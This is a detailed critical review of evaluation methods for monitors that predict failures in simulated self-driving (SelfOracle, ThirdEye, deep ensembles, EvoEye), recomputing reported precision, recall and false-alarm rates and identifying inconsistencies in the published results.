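The two areas differ so much because of the base rate. The totals for the VAE at the 5% budget include about 16 safe windows for each pre-failure window. With equal numbers of each, the same true- and false-positive rates would give a precision of 87%. With the actual numbers, reaching 50% precision would require cutting the false-positive rate from 11.9% to 4.7% with no loss of recall.

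The base rate also differs between the three driving networks, and precision differs with it:

| Driving network | Pre-failure windows | AUC-ROC | AUC-PR | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2 | 196 | 0.902 | 0.354 | 76.0% | 32.9% |
| Epoch | 209 | 0.904 | 0.391 | 75.6% | 32.3% |
| Chauffeur | 121 | 0.951 | 0.242 | 81.0% | 20.0% |

SelfOracle had its highest AUC-ROC with Chauffeur and also its lowest precision, at four false alarms for every true one. Chauffeur failed less often than the other networks in the same weather, so fewer alarms came before a failure. This kind of monitor becomes less precise as the driving network improves, because its alarms depend on the weather and not on how well the network drives in it.

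The LSTM, the variant mentioned earlier, had the highest AUC-PR but caught under 10% of pre-failure windows at its own threshold. Its AUC-ROC of 0.915 was also close to the VAE's. Its threshold was so high that it also raised almost no alarms in sunshine, although the allowed false-alarm rate was 5%.

### How well the false-alarm budgets held

The paper presents the false-alarm rates in sunshine as evidence that the Gamma distribution fits. With a target false-alarm rate of 5%, the simple, deep and variational autoencoders had rates between 4.5% and 5.2%. The convolutional autoencoder's rate was 2.2%, and the LSTM's rounded to zero.

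False-alarm rates matched the target less closely when it was 1%. Only the deep autoencoder came close, at 0.9%. The simple and variational autoencoders had rates of 0.2%, and DeepRoad's rate was four times the target. A rate below the target means that the threshold is higher than it needs to be, so the predictor catches fewer failures than it could have while staying within the target.

Even the match at 5% is weaker evidence than it seems, because the Gamma distribution describes single frames, whereas the reported rate is over 30-frame windows after smoothing. The size of the sunny test is also unclear. The paper refers to 23,728 normal windows in connection with these results, but the 122,432 images from the sunny drives would fill only about 4,081 windows of 30 frames. The table gives rates for these drives but no counts.

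The VAE exceeded both false-alarm targets in bad weather. Its false-positive rate rose from 4.6% in sunshine to 11.9% at the looser threshold, and from 0.2% to 5.2% at the stricter one. The paper describes the increases as moderate, at five and four percentage points, but those figures come from rounding the results down and comparing them with the targets. The increases over the rates in sunshine are 7.3 and 5.0 points, and at the stricter threshold false alarms became more than 20 times as frequent. The researchers expected some increase because the monitor treats mild rain or fog as unusual even though it isn't bad enough to cause a failure.

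The study scores the monitor as a predictor of crashes, so an alarm in fog counts as false if the car drives through safely. The same alarm would be correct if the monitor's purpose were to report unfamiliar conditions.

### The comparison with DeepRoad

DeepRoad, a system for testing self-driving software, includes a check on whether a new image resembles the training images. It extracts visual features with a network trained to recognise everyday objects, reduces them to three numbers, and measures the distance to the nearest training images. DeepRoad's code wasn't public, so Stocco and colleagues wrote their own version. They gave it 3,000 training images instead of the original 600 and set its threshold the same way as SelfOracle's.

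At the 5% budget, the VAE caught 77% of pre-failure windows with a false-positive rate of 11.9%, while DeepRoad caught 33% with a rate of 9.7%. At the 1% budget, the VAE caught more of these windows and had a lower false-positive rate. It was also faster, taking about 3 milliseconds per image compared with DeepRoad's 45.

The result is good evidence that reconstruction error predicts failures better than DeepRoad's check does. It is weaker evidence that SelfOracle predicts failures well in absolute terms, because DeepRoad's check was designed to reject unsuitable images, not to warn of a crash several seconds ahead. The study includes no simpler baseline, such as a monitor that receives only the current intensity of the rain or fog.

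### Headline rates from two thresholds

According to the introduction of the 2019 preprint, SelfOracle anticipates 77% of failures with a "corresponding" false-alarm rate of 1% in normal conditions. No row of the results table contains that pair. At the threshold that catches 77% of failures, the false-alarm rate in sunshine is 4.6%. The stricter threshold, set for a target false-alarm rate of 1%, catches 56% of failures and has a measured rate of 0.2%. The introduction appears to combine the share of failures caught at the first threshold with the target false-alarm rate of the second.

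For an operator, the difference is between 12 and about 55 false alarms an hour in good weather, counting each three-second window with an alarm once. The version published in 2020 omits the 1% figure. Its abstract and introduction still give the 77% without a false-alarm rate beside it, and its conclusion describes the false-alarm rate as low. It also drops a claim that SelfOracle's false-positive rate was almost three times better than DeepRoad's. At the 5% budget, SelfOracle's rate was slightly worse.

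A two-page summary of the same experiment, *Predicting Safety-Critical Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Autoencoders* by Stocco, Weiss and colleagues, contains a different error. It reports that the VAE correctly predicted 589 of 765 failures, with "84/765 false alarms (11%)". The full paper's table has 405 true positives out of 526 windows and 1,027 false positives. The summary's counts are 77% and 11% of 765. But a false-positive rate is a share of safe windows, so multiplying it by the number of failures gives a meaningless count, in this case one-twelfth of the real one. Precision calculated from the summary would be 88% instead of 28%.

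### The false alarms left out of the count

The 11.9% may be much too low, because the researchers count only the first of several consecutive false alarms. They assume that an alarm immediately starts a recovery manoeuvre, so further alarms straight afterwards have no effect.

At the 1% budget, the convolutional autoencoder raised no alarms, so no windows were excluded and its results include 16,242 safe windows. The VAE's results at the 5% budget include only 8,649 safe windows from the same drives, leaving out 7,593.

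If every missing window contained a repeated false alarm, the VAE raised alarms in 1,027 + 7,593 = 8,620 of the 16,242 safe windows, or 53%. Precision per window would be 4.5%, compared with a base rate of 3.1%. A monitor that raised alarms at random in 53% of windows would catch 53% of pre-failure windows, so the VAE's recall of 77% would be a modest improvement on chance.

The 53% is an upper limit, and it depends on the assumption that the exclusion rule removed only windows with alarms. The paper's description of the rule supports this assumption, but the reported AUC-ROC of 0.924 doesn't fit with a false-positive rate of 53%. If recall is 77% at that rate, it can be at most 77% at every lower false-positive rate and at most 100% at every higher one, so the area under the curve can't exceed 0.53 × 0.77 + 0.47 × 1, or about 0.88. Either the researchers also excluded repeated alarms when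 they calculated the area, or fewer than 53% of safe windows had an alarm. If they calculated the area over all the windows, the share of safe windows with an alarm was at most 33%. The researchers have released the study's data and code, and recounting the alarms from them would settle the question.

One reasonable argument for merging repeated alarms is that a driver experiences a 25-second alarm as one event rather than eight. But the simulated car drove on without carrying out a recovery manoeuvre. The missing windows also average more than seven for each false alarm counted, while the healing period lasts only two windows. A real car that recovered for two windows and then met the same fog would raise another alarm and start another manoeuvre.

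The exclusion is also one-sided. The number of pre-failure windows stays at 526 for all the single-image autoencoders at both thresholds, so the researchers did not exclude a correct alarm when it continued an earlier false one. An alarm that sounded continuously for the half minute before a crash would count as one false positive and one true positive.

This makes the F1 scores hard to interpret. The safe windows in the 63 drives form at most 589 unbroken stretches, one before each of the 526 warning windows and one at the end of each drive. If each stretch counts as a single false alarm, a monitor that raises an alarm all the time has 526 true positives and at most 589 false positives. Its precision is at least 47% and its F1 at least 0.64, well above the VAE's 0.41. Its false-positive rate of 100% would show that it is a poor monitor, but ranking by F1 alone would put it first.

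SelfOracle still outperforms DeepRoad after the correction, but by a smaller margin. Under the same assumption, DeepRoad raised alarms in up to 28% of safe windows at the 5% budget, about half the VAE's share, so the two false-positive rates of 9.7% and 11.9% were less comparable than they looked. A fairer comparison uses the VAE at its stricter threshold, where it raised alarms in up to 31% of safe windows and caught 56% of pre-failure windows, while DeepRoad caught 33%.

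### Six seconds in advance

According to the abstract, SelfOracle predicts failures up to six seconds ahead. To test this, the researchers lengthened the reaction period, which moves the warning window further from the failure, and recalculated AUC-PR. It barely fell, even with a reaction period of 60 frames (about six seconds), although they had expected prediction to become harder.

They advise caution about this result. The tracks had a fairly high level of unusual weather throughout, so an image from well before a failure looked almost as strange as one from just before it. A monitor that only detected bad weather would produce the same flat curve, because the weather changed slowly and was bad both before and between failures.

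A stricter test would compare windows with equally bad weather, some followed by a failure and some not. The study doesn't report such a test. Its results show that failures are more common when the camera image looks unusual, but not that SelfOracle can pick out the moment in a rainstorm when the car is about to leave the road.

### Retraining to reduce false alarms

Stocco and Tonella (2021), two of the researchers behind the first study, acknowledge its "non-negligible percentage of false positives" in *Confidence-driven Weighted Retraining for Predicting Safety-Critical Failures in Autonomous Driving Systems*. They attribute these false alarms to kinds of normal scene that were rare in the training data, so the autoencoder reconstructed them badly.

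Their method treats an alarm as probably false if the car stays near the centre of the road, or if the driving network's repeated predictions for the same image agree closely. It then retrains the autoencoder with more weight on the images it rebuilds badly. In the configuration the researchers recommend, the average number of probable false-alarm frames per track in sunshine fell from 149 to 11. In rain, precision rose from 70% to 90% and recall from 73% to 91%. Prediction worked about equally well from one to three seconds before a failure and became worse beyond four seconds, unlike in the first study.

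Stocco and Tonella label these results "FPR95", but their threshold is the 95th percentile of errors in normal driving, which corresponds to a 5% false-alarm budget, not 95% recall. Their 90% precision also isn't comparable with SelfOracle's original 28%, because they measured recall on rainy drives and false alarms on sunny ones. The test therefore left out safe driving in bad weather, which had produced the false alarms that lowered the original precision to 28%.

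## ThirdEye and deep ensembles: when the ranking of predictors reverses

Two later studies compared SelfOracle with newer monitors in the same simulator and on the same three collections of drives. In 2022, *ThirdEye*, by Stocco, Paulo Nunes, Marcelo d'Amorim and Tonella, introduced a monitor of that name and ranked it well above SelfOracle. In 2024, *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, by Ruben Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, ranked SelfOracle above ThirdEye, and ranked both below a third monitor that measures how much several copies of the driving network disagree.

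### Attention maps and disagreeing copies

Both studies used DAVE-2, one of the three driving networks from the SelfOracle study. ThirdEye computes its score from an attention map, which shows how strongly each pixel of the camera image influences the steering angle. To make the map, it takes the derivative of the angle with respect to every pixel, repeats this for 20 noisy copies of the image and averages the results. In normal driving, the map highlights the edges of the lane. Before a failure, much of the attention may move to the background.

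The researchers tried three ways of turning a map into a number: its average intensity, the average change from one map to the next, and an autoencoder's error in reconstructing the map. The third applies SelfOracle's method to attention maps instead of camera images. The average change and the autoencoder error did equally well overall, and the 2024 study used the average change.

The 2024 study's best monitor is a deep ensemble, a set of networks with the same design and training images but different random starting values. Each network proposes a steering angle, and the score is the variance of the proposals:

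score = (1/N) × Σ (angle from network n − mean angle)²

If five networks output 1, 2, 2, 2 and 3 degrees, the score is 0.4. If they output −10, 0, 3, 5 and 12 degrees, the mean is still 2 but the score is 51.6. The outputs tend to be close together for images like those in the networks' training data and further apart for others.

Grewal and colleagues also tested MC-Dropout, which needs only one network. It runs the network many times on each image, switching off random neurons each time, and again measures the spread of the angles. Its best version scored about the same as SelfOracle.

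### From a score to an alarm

The three collections of drives, or benchmarks, contain 71 one-lap drives:

- Extreme weather: 21 drives from the SelfOracle study, with rain, snow, fog and changes of light.
- Moderate weather: 30 drives with rain, snow or fog at ten intensities, but in normal daylight.
- Faulty networks: 20 sunny drives by versions of DAVE-2 that researchers had damaged on purpose, for example with wrong labels in the training data. The papers call these "mutants".

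For each failure, the researchers examined a one-second window one, two or three seconds before it. They considered three seconds enough time to avoid a failure at 30 miles per hour. An alarm in the window counts as a true positive, and no alarm counts as a false negative.

The 2022 study compared two ways of combining the frame scores in a window, the mean and the maximum. A single high frame score can push the maximum over the threshold but barely moves the mean. The maximum also needs a higher threshold. If each of the 15 frames in a window independently has a 5% chance of exceeding the threshold in normal driving, the maximum will exceed it in 54% of normal windows. Reducing that to 5% requires a threshold that only about 0.3% of single frames exceed.

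The researchers therefore combined the scores first and set the threshold afterwards. As with SelfOracle, they fitted a Gamma distribution to scores from normal driving and chose one of its percentiles as the threshold. The papers call this percentile the confidence level, so a level of 0.95 corresponds to a target false-alarm rate of 5%.

Because the higher threshold works against the maximum, the researchers wrote that only an experiment could show which method is better. The maximum did clearly better, raising ThirdEye's F3 from 61 to 85, on a scale of 0 to 100, and SelfOracle's from 39 to 57. But the researchers compared the methods on the same drives they used for the final results, so a fair estimate of the better method's performance would need new drives.

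Both studies rank monitors by F3, on the grounds that a missed failure is very serious in a safety-critical system, while a false alarm merely annoys the driver. This reasoning suits a warning light better than an automatic brake, since needless braking can be dangerous.

### The two rankings

The table gives each monitor's averages over the three benchmarks and the three window positions. The last column is calculated from precision and recall, and is approximate because the published figures are averages.

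| Study | Monitor | Confidence level | Precision | Recall | F3 | False alarms per 100 failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | ThirdEye | 0.95 | 44 | 99 | 85 | 126 |
| 2022 | SelfOracle | 0.95 | 31 | 86 | 57 | 191 |
| 2024 | Ensemble of 50 networks | 0.999 | 96 | 94 | 94 | 4 |
| 2024 | SelfOracle | 0.99 | 60 | 79 | 75 | 53 |
| 2024 | ThirdEye | 0.95 | 24 | 88 | 66 | 279 |

The reversal didn't happen on every benchmark. ThirdEye led on the faulty networks in both studies, and SelfOracle overtook it only in bad weather:

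| F3 | Extreme weather | Moderate weather | Faulty networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ThirdEye, 2022 | 80 | 80 | 96 |
| SelfOracle, 2022 | 33 | 69 | 69 |
| ThirdEye, 2024 | 66 | 47 | 84 |
| SelfOracle, 2024 | 92 | 76 | 57 |
| Ensemble of 50, 2024 | 100 | 90 | 93 |

The overall averages give each benchmark equal weight, so weather counts for two-thirds. In the 2022 study, however, the faulty networks produced 66% of the failures. Weighting the 2024 scores by those shares puts ThirdEye back ahead of SelfOracle, at about 75 to 66. ThirdEye leads once the faulty networks carry slightly more than half the weight. The order of these two monitors therefore depends on whether a developer worries more about bad weather or a badly trained network. The ensemble beats both under any weighting.

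### An F3 of 33 that should be about 68

The 2022 gap is partly due to one doubtful number. On the extreme-weather benchmark, the study lists SelfOracle with a precision of 23, a recall of 87 and an F3 of 33. The formula gives

F3 = 10 × 0.23 × 0.87 / (9 × 0.23 + 0.87) = 0.68

or 68 on the papers' scale. Averaging could explain some of the difference. The researchers averaged the results over driving conditions, and the average of several F3 scores is never higher than the F3 of the average precision and recall. But a drop from 68 to 33 would take a very lopsided set of results, such as perfect precision in about a fifth of the conditions and about 2% in the rest.

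A mistake in the table is more likely. It lists the same F3 scores for SelfOracle (33, 32 and 33 for the three window positions) under both the maximum and the mean, even though precision and recall differ between the two. Averaging can't fully explain ThirdEye's scores either. For its autoencoder version on this benchmark, the table lists an F3 of 79 but the formula gives 72, and averaging over the same conditions could only have made the listed score lower than the formula's result.

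If SelfOracle's score on extreme weather were 68 instead of 33, its overall F3 in 2022 would be about 69. ThirdEye would still score higher overall, but by 16 points instead of 28. Its reported advantage on extreme weather would shrink from 142% to about 18%.

### What changed between 2022 and 2024

Grewal and colleagues changed the confidence levels, trying five from 0.95 to 0.99999, and reported each monitor at the level where its F3 was best. They describe no separate drives for choosing the level, so they apparently chose it on the evaluation data. A developer can't do that, because the failures needed to find the best threshold haven't happened yet. *EvoEye* (2026), by contrast, reports results at false-positive targets of 5% and 1%.

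The search also favoured the new monitors. The researchers built 30 ensembles and 63 versions of MC-Dropout, then picked the top three of each by AUC-ROC. They used only one version each of SelfOracle and ThirdEye. This difference probably matters little for the ensembles' lead, since they did well at all five confidence levels, but it matters more for the closer comparison between SelfOracle and ThirdEye.

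ThirdEye used a confidence level of 0.95 in both studies, so a change in confidence level can't explain its fall from 85 to 66. SelfOracle's confidence level rose from 0.95 to 0.99. On moderate weather and on the faulty networks, its precision rose and its recall fell, as expected from a stricter threshold. But on extreme weather, recall rose from 87 to 95 and precision from 23 to 72. Raising the threshold can't increase recall if the windows and scores stay the same, so something else must have changed too.

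One possible explanation is the length of the windows. Grewal and colleagues used the actual frame rate of each drive. They report that the earlier work used 15 frames for every window, although the benchmarks came from different machines with different frame rates. The SelfOracle recordings have 10 to 13 frames per second, so 15 frames last 1.2 to 1.5 seconds, and three consecutive windows of that length reach back 3.5 to 4.5 seconds from the failure. The corrected windows are closer to the failure, which could have raised SelfOracle's recall.

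The paper attributes the change in both older monitors' results to the new windows, but it is inconsistent about which benchmarks were corrected. The description of the experiment mentions all three, while the discussion mentions only extreme weather. If only extreme weather was corrected, ThirdEye's results on moderate weather should have stayed roughly the same, but they fell the furthest, from 80 to 47.

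The number of failures also fell, from 349 to 265, although the drives came from the 2022 study. The paper doesn't explain what happened to the other 84. If most of them were easy for ThirdEye to predict, leaving them out would lower its recall.

With the probable misprint corrected, SelfOracle's score rose by about 6 points between the studies and ThirdEye's fell by 19. ThirdEye's drop therefore accounts for most of the observed reversal, and it happened at an unchanged confidence level. The choice of confidence level may still have been decisive, because the new windows and failure counts might have lowered SelfOracle's score too if the stricter threshold hadn't compensated. Testing both monitors at 0.95 on a single list of failures, with the old windows and the new ones, would separate these causes. Both teams have published their code and data.

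SelfOracle is still a standard baseline. In *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Naziri, Lambertenghi and colleagues (2025) call it a state-of-the-art failure predictor and report that their tool, which looks for near misses in simulated traffic, exposed 38% more failures than SelfOracle did.

### False alarms from a normal lap

Each paper contradicts itself about where the false alarms come from. Both say that the researchers counted false positives and true negatives on normal, sunny drives. The researchers' slides for *ThirdEye* likewise take false positives from a "nominal window" and true positives from the detection window. Yet both papers also say that precision is lower than the confidence level because the researchers measured it in anomalous conditions.

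That explanation confuses the false-alarm rate with precision. A 5% false-alarm budget doesn't imply 95% precision, because precision also depends on how common failures are. If the data contained only normal laps, any alarm would be false and precision would be zero.

The published numbers fit the first account, in which false alarms come from normal laps. The 2022 study used one normal lap for each benchmark. The 20 drives with faulty networks had about 230 failures, or 11.5 per drive, and the 51 drives in bad weather had about 119, or 2.3 per drive. Suppose ThirdEye caught every failure and raised five false alarms on the normal lap, and the researchers counted those same five against each drive. Precision would be 11.5 / 16.5, or 70%, for the faulty networks and 2.3 / 7.3, or 32%, for bad weather. The reported figures are 69% for the faulty networks and 30% and 34% for the two weather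 benchmarks. ThirdEye's precision looks better on the faulty networks mainly because those cars have more failures per drive.

This way of counting leaves out the safe parts of the drives in bad weather. A light and rain sensor that raised an alarm whenever the weather wasn't sunny would catch every failure on the two weather benchmarks. It would have no false alarms on the normal laps, so its precision, recall and F3 would all be 100. The 50-network ensemble has the same scores on extreme weather. The ensemble may be detecting failures in a much more sophisticated way than the sensor would, but these scores don't show whether it is.

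The original SelfOracle study did count false alarms in bad weather. At a nominal false-alarm rate of 1%, SelfOracle's precision was 32% over three driving networks. In the 2024 study, at the same nominal rate, its precision was 72% on extreme weather.

Results in moderate weather are better evidence that the monitors respond to more than the weather. The ensemble's recall in these conditions is 100% at one and two seconds before the failure but 70% at three, whereas an alarm that responded only to the weather would sound equally often at all three times. But the recall of all eight monitors in the 2024 table drops to between 62% and 79% at three seconds, even though their methods differ, so some of the drop may come from the windows, for example if some failures happened too soon after the start of a drive or an earlier failure.

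### Precision set by the number of laps

The false alarms come from normal laps, so precision depends on how many normal laps the researchers include. The next table varies only that number. It uses the reconstructed monitor from above, which catches all 2.3 failures per drive in bad weather and raises five false alarms per normal lap.

| Normal laps per drive with failures | False alarms | Precision | F3 |
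|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 48% | 90 |
| 1 | 5 | 32% | 82 |
| 2 | 10 | 19% | 70 |
| 10 | 50 | 4% | 32 |

A real car would drive far more than ten normal laps for each lap with a failure. Recall and the false-positive rate are the same in every row.

F3 falls much more slowly than precision in the first three rows. When a monitor catches every failure, F3 simplifies to 10TP / (10TP + FP), so a monitor that raises three false alarms for each true one still scores 77. SelfOracle scored slightly less in 2024, at 75, when it raised about two false alarms for every three true ones. Under F1, the first monitor would score 40 and SelfOracle about 68.

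SelfOracle still had a higher F3 than ThirdEye in the 2024 figures, because ThirdEye raised so many more false alarms. For every 100 failures, ThirdEye caught nine more than SelfOracle and raised about 226 more false alarms, or 25 for each extra failure caught. In F3, one miss counts as much as nine false alarms. For an operator who would accept 25 or more false alarms to avoid one miss, ThirdEye is the better choice even on these figures.

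According to the abstract of the 2024 paper, deep ensembles caught most failures without false alarms. This is true of the 50-network ensemble on extreme weather. The ensembles of five and ten networks caught every failure there, but with a precision of only 42%. With two failures per drive, this precision means about three false alarms on the normal lap.

In these tables, however, precision below 100% doesn't always mean a false alarm. On moderate weather, the 50-network ensemble has a precision of 100% at one and two seconds but 72% at three. The normal laps and the threshold were the same throughout, so the number of false alarms shouldn't have changed. The researchers probably recorded a precision of zero for drives in which the monitor raised no correct alarm, so a miss would lower both precision and recall.

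One normal lap is also too short to confirm a very low false-alarm rate. The 2024 evaluation set has 380,717 images, or about 5,100 per lap. At 13 frames per second, that is roughly 400 one-second windows. If a monitor raises no alarm in 400 independent windows, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as 0.7%, or about 27 false alarms per hour. At a confidence level of 0.999, the ensemble's threshold is meant to allow only 0.1%, or about four per hour. The papers describe no normal laps other than those used to set the thresholds. If the researchers counted false alarms on the same laps, the counts measure how well the Gamma distribution fits those laps, not how the monitor would perform on a new one.

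### Does a monitor need to look inside the network?

The 2022 study's main argument for ThirdEye is that a monitor with access only to camera images can't detect a fault in the driving network. The drives with faulty networks, in normal road and weather conditions, support this argument. SelfOracle's recall dropped from 97% one second before the failure to 54% three seconds before, while ThirdEye's stayed at 100%. In one example, SelfOracle's error rose above the threshold only after the car had left the road.

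But an alarm that never stops would also have 100% recall at every distance. The researchers set ThirdEye's threshold on laps by the undamaged network and applied it to attention maps from the damaged ones. A damaged network may produce unusual maps all the time, even when it drives well. The researchers attribute the steady recall to the high internal uncertainty that these cars always have. The false-alarm count wouldn't reveal a constant alarm, because it comes from laps by the undamaged network. Such an alarm could still be useful before a drive, as a sign that the network isn't fit for the road, but it wouldn't predict when the car will fail.

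The ensemble's result weakens the argument for a different reason. Grewal and colleagues kept only networks that could drive several laps without failing, and they describe no ensembles of damaged ones. They computed 15.7 million scores on the 380,717 images, or about 41 per image, so they seem to have run their monitors on existing recordings. On the faulty-network benchmark, the ensemble apparently consisted of sound networks run on images from a car that a faulty network was driving. It caught 93% of the failures without any data from inside the faulty network. When the car drifted, the camera would have shown the road from an unfamiliar position, which may have been enough to make the sound networks disagree.

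If that reading is right, the ensemble worked as an independent, external check. The ensembles were also fast, taking 2.5 milliseconds per image with five networks and 17.7 with fifty, while ThirdEye was about 100 times slower.

A later test on other driving systems also found that a monitor can predict failures well without access to the inside of a network. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* compared monitors trained on a network's internal activations with monitors that used only information available outside it. For a map-drawing network, the external monitor had an AUC-ROC of 0.825, compared with 0.780 for the internal one. For a network that plans a car's path, the external monitor used the car's current motion, the driving command and the planned path, and scored 0.924, compared with 0.868 for the internal one. Unlike SelfOracle and ThirdEye, these monitors learned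 from labelled failures, so the results don't settle which of those two is better. They do show that developers should test a monitor without internal access before crediting that access for a good score.

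## EvoEye: one monitor counted by frame and by journey

The SelfOracle and ThirdEye studies scored their monitors on windows of about one to three seconds. A July 2026 study scored a monitor called EvoEye both by single frames and by whole drives. At the same threshold, EvoEye raised false alarms on 7% of safe frames and in 84% of safe drives.

EvoEye predicts collisions for Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system. Mingfei Cheng, Lionel Briand and Xiaofei Xie described it in the paper *EvoEye* and tested it in CARLA, a driving simulator. Apollo divides the driving among modules: perception detects other vehicles, prediction estimates where they will go, planning chooses a path, and control sets the steering, throttle and brakes. EvoEye takes the messages these modules send as its input.

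For each frame, a separate small neural network turns each module's message into a list of numbers. Further layers combine the four lists, then combine the results from the last five frames, and output a score between 0 and 1. The researchers trained the monitor on recorded frames and labelled a frame positive if a collision followed within three seconds, with no minimum time set aside for reaction. They chose three seconds because earlier work treats the last 0.5 to 3 seconds before impact as useful for preventive action.

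The test covers two dangerous situations. On the highway, six other vehicles cut in or brake suddenly. At the intersection, which has no protected turn, five vehicles turn or cross in front of the car. The researchers randomized the vehicles' speeds, positions and timings.

| | Highway | Intersection |
|---|---|---|
| Test drives | 75 | 132 |
| Drives that end in a collision | 25 (33%) | 99 (75%) |
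| Frames | 32,546 | 29,783 |
| Positive frames | 1,242 (3.8%) | 4,551 (15.3%) |

EvoEye was compared with three other monitors. The first is a time-to-collision rule, which divides the distance to another vehicle by the speed at which the gap is closing and raises an alarm when the result is low. The second, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), is a set of formulas for safe distances. The third is an autoencoder modelled on SelfOracle that takes Apollo's messages as input instead of camera images.

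### Thresholds carried from validation to test

For each monitor, the researchers set two thresholds on separate validation drives, aiming for false alarms on 5% and 1% of safe frames, and applied them unchanged to the test drives. In the 2024 ensemble study, by contrast, the thresholds were apparently chosen on the evaluation data.

The paper reports precision and recall on the test drives but not the false-positive rates that the thresholds produced there. Those rates follow from the published numbers. For the highway and the 5% target, precision is 21.7% and recall 48.9%:

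1. EvoEye caught 48.9% of the 1,242 positive frames, or 607.
2. These were 21.7% of all frames with an alarm, so about 2,800 frames had one.
3. About 2,190 of those alarms were false.
4. The test has 32,546 − 1,242 = 31,304 safe frames, and 2,190 / 31,304 is 7.0%.

| EvoEye, by frame | Highway, 5% target | Highway, 1% target | Intersection, 5% target | Intersection, 1% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
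| Precision | 21.7% | 34.8% | 71.1% | 86.3% |
| Recall | 48.9% | 25.0% | 64.8% | 25.2% |
| F1 | 30.1 | 29.1 | 67.8 | 39.0 |
| Actual false-positive rate | 7.0% | 1.9% | 4.8% | 0.7% |

AUC-ROC is 0.774 on the highway and 0.918 at the intersection, and the corresponding AUC-PR values are 0.219 and 0.718. Much of the gap in precision comes from the difference in base rates. If 15.3% of the highway frames were positive, as at the intersection, precision on the highway would be 56% with the true- and false-positive rates unchanged.

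On the highway, the actual false-positive rate was two-fifths above the looser target and almost double the stricter one. Some error is normal. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, set thresholds for a 5% rate on 1,000 simulated datasets, and the true rate exceeded 5% in about half of them. Their remedy is to aim lower, by an amount that depends on the number of safe scores, n. Sort these scores from lowest to highest and use the kth as the threshold. The probability that the true false-positive rate exceeds α is then at most

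Σ C(n, j) × (1 − α)^j × α^(n − j), summed from j = k to j = n

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j items out of n. The evaluator uses the smallest k for which this sum is below a chosen tolerance, such as 5%.

The highway validation set has 10,029 safe frames. A threshold at exactly 5% leaves 501 of them above it, while the rule would allow about 465. That correction is too small to have prevented a rate of 7.0%. The formula assumes independent scores, but these frames come from only 25 drives, so a few unusual drives can shift the threshold a lot. The error can be much larger than EvoEye's. For one robot monitor in *RESCUE* (2026), a 5% target on validation data led to a false-alarm rate of 26.5%.

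EvoEye still leads the other monitors after accounting for actual false-positive rates. On the highway, the autoencoder caught 11.1% of positive frames with an actual false-positive rate of 7.3%, a slightly higher rate than EvoEye's. At the intersection, the time-to-collision rule caught 35.0% of positive frames with a false-positive rate of 6.0%, while EvoEye caught 64.8% with a rate of 4.8%.

The check matters more for the second stage of training, which gives EvoEye its name. All the results so far are for the monitor before this stage. For six hours, the researchers generated new drives, concentrating on conditions in which the monitor had made large errors, and retrained it after every 20 drives. At the intersection, recall at the 1% target rose from 25.2% to 48.4%. The researchers attribute the gains to wider coverage "while controlling false alarms". The claim about false alarms holds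 on the highway, where the false-positive rates barely changed. At the intersection, however, the false-positive rate at the 1% target rose from about 0.7% to 1.6%, and lowering the original monitor's threshold would also have raised its recall.

Part of the improvement is real, since AUC-ROC rose from 0.918 to 0.943. A fairer comparison is with a version that the researchers retrained for the same six hours on randomly chosen drives. That version also had a false-positive rate of about 1.6%, and its recall was 42.0%, so the targeted search added about six points of recall over random drives.

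### From 7% of frames to 84% of drives

When the researchers score whole drives, a collision counts as detected if the monitor raises an alarm at any time in that drive. An alarm in a drive without a collision is a false positive. With the threshold for the 5% target, EvoEye detected all 25 highway collisions with a precision of 37.3%. It therefore raised an alarm in 67 drives (25 / 0.373), including 42 of the 50 safe highway drives, which is a false-alarm rate of 84%. The paper lists this result under the heading "FPR = 0.05", which is the target for frames.

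| EvoEye, by drive | Highway, 5% target | Highway, 1% target | Intersection, 5% target | Intersection, 1% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions detected | 25 of 25 | 21 of 25 | 98 of 99 | 64 of 99 |
| Safe drives with an alarm | 42 of 50 | 30 of 50 | 26 of 33 | 4 of 33 |
| Precision | 37.3% | 41.2% | 79.0% | 94.1% |
| F1 | 54.3 | 55.3 | 87.9 | 76.6 |

Both false-positive rates are correct. Highway drives average 434 frames, and 7% of that is about 30 frames, or less than two seconds. One short false alarm in most drives is enough to produce the 84%.

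If an alarm applies the brakes, the rate per drive is closer to what a passenger would notice. The highway test lasts about half an hour in total, so alarms in 42 safe drives amount to more than one false alarm a minute. Ordinary motorway driving has fewer sudden cut-ins and would probably set off fewer alarms, but it also has far fewer collisions. If one such drive in 1,000 ended in a collision and EvoEye's rates stayed the same, it would raise an alarm in about 840 safe drives for each collision it detected.

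An evaluator who cares about the false-alarm rate per drive can set the threshold using whole drives. In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) compared thresholds set by short interval and by window for a model that predicts when a driver will take over from a driver-assistance system. A threshold aimed at false alarms in 5% of intervals gave a rate of 5.3% per interval but 10.0% per window, because a window contains several intervals. Setting the threshold from the highest score in each window lowered the per-window rate to 5.3%, but the model then predicted 48.0% of takeovers instead of 57.1%.

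For EvoEye, this would take more validation data. By the formula of Tong and colleagues, an evaluator needs at least 59 safe drives to be 95% confident that no more than 5% of safe drives will have an alarm, because 0.95 to the power of 59 is just under 0.05. The highway validation set has 19 safe drives. Even with the threshold set at the highest score in those 19 drives, the evaluator could be 95% confident only that the share is below about 15%.

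Counting separate alarms is a compromise between counting frames and counting drives. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* treats an unbroken run of alarms as one event and fixes the number of false events per minute. It defines a collision episode as a stretch in which the car's planned path comes too close to another road user. Depending on the driving system, the study's best monitor detected 34% to 54% of these episodes at one false event every two minutes, and 71% to 84% at one every 30 seconds. The test data contain only 50 minutes of driving, too little to measure a rate of one false alarm an hour.

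*BATON* (2026), a benchmark on switches between human and automated driving, has about 17 hours of test data. At one false alarm an hour, the monitors it lists predicted at most 28% of the switches.

### The always-alarm baseline

A monitor that raises an alarm in every drive, the always-alarm baseline, provides a floor for EvoEye's F1 scores. If the base rate is b, it scores

F1 = 2b / (1 + b)

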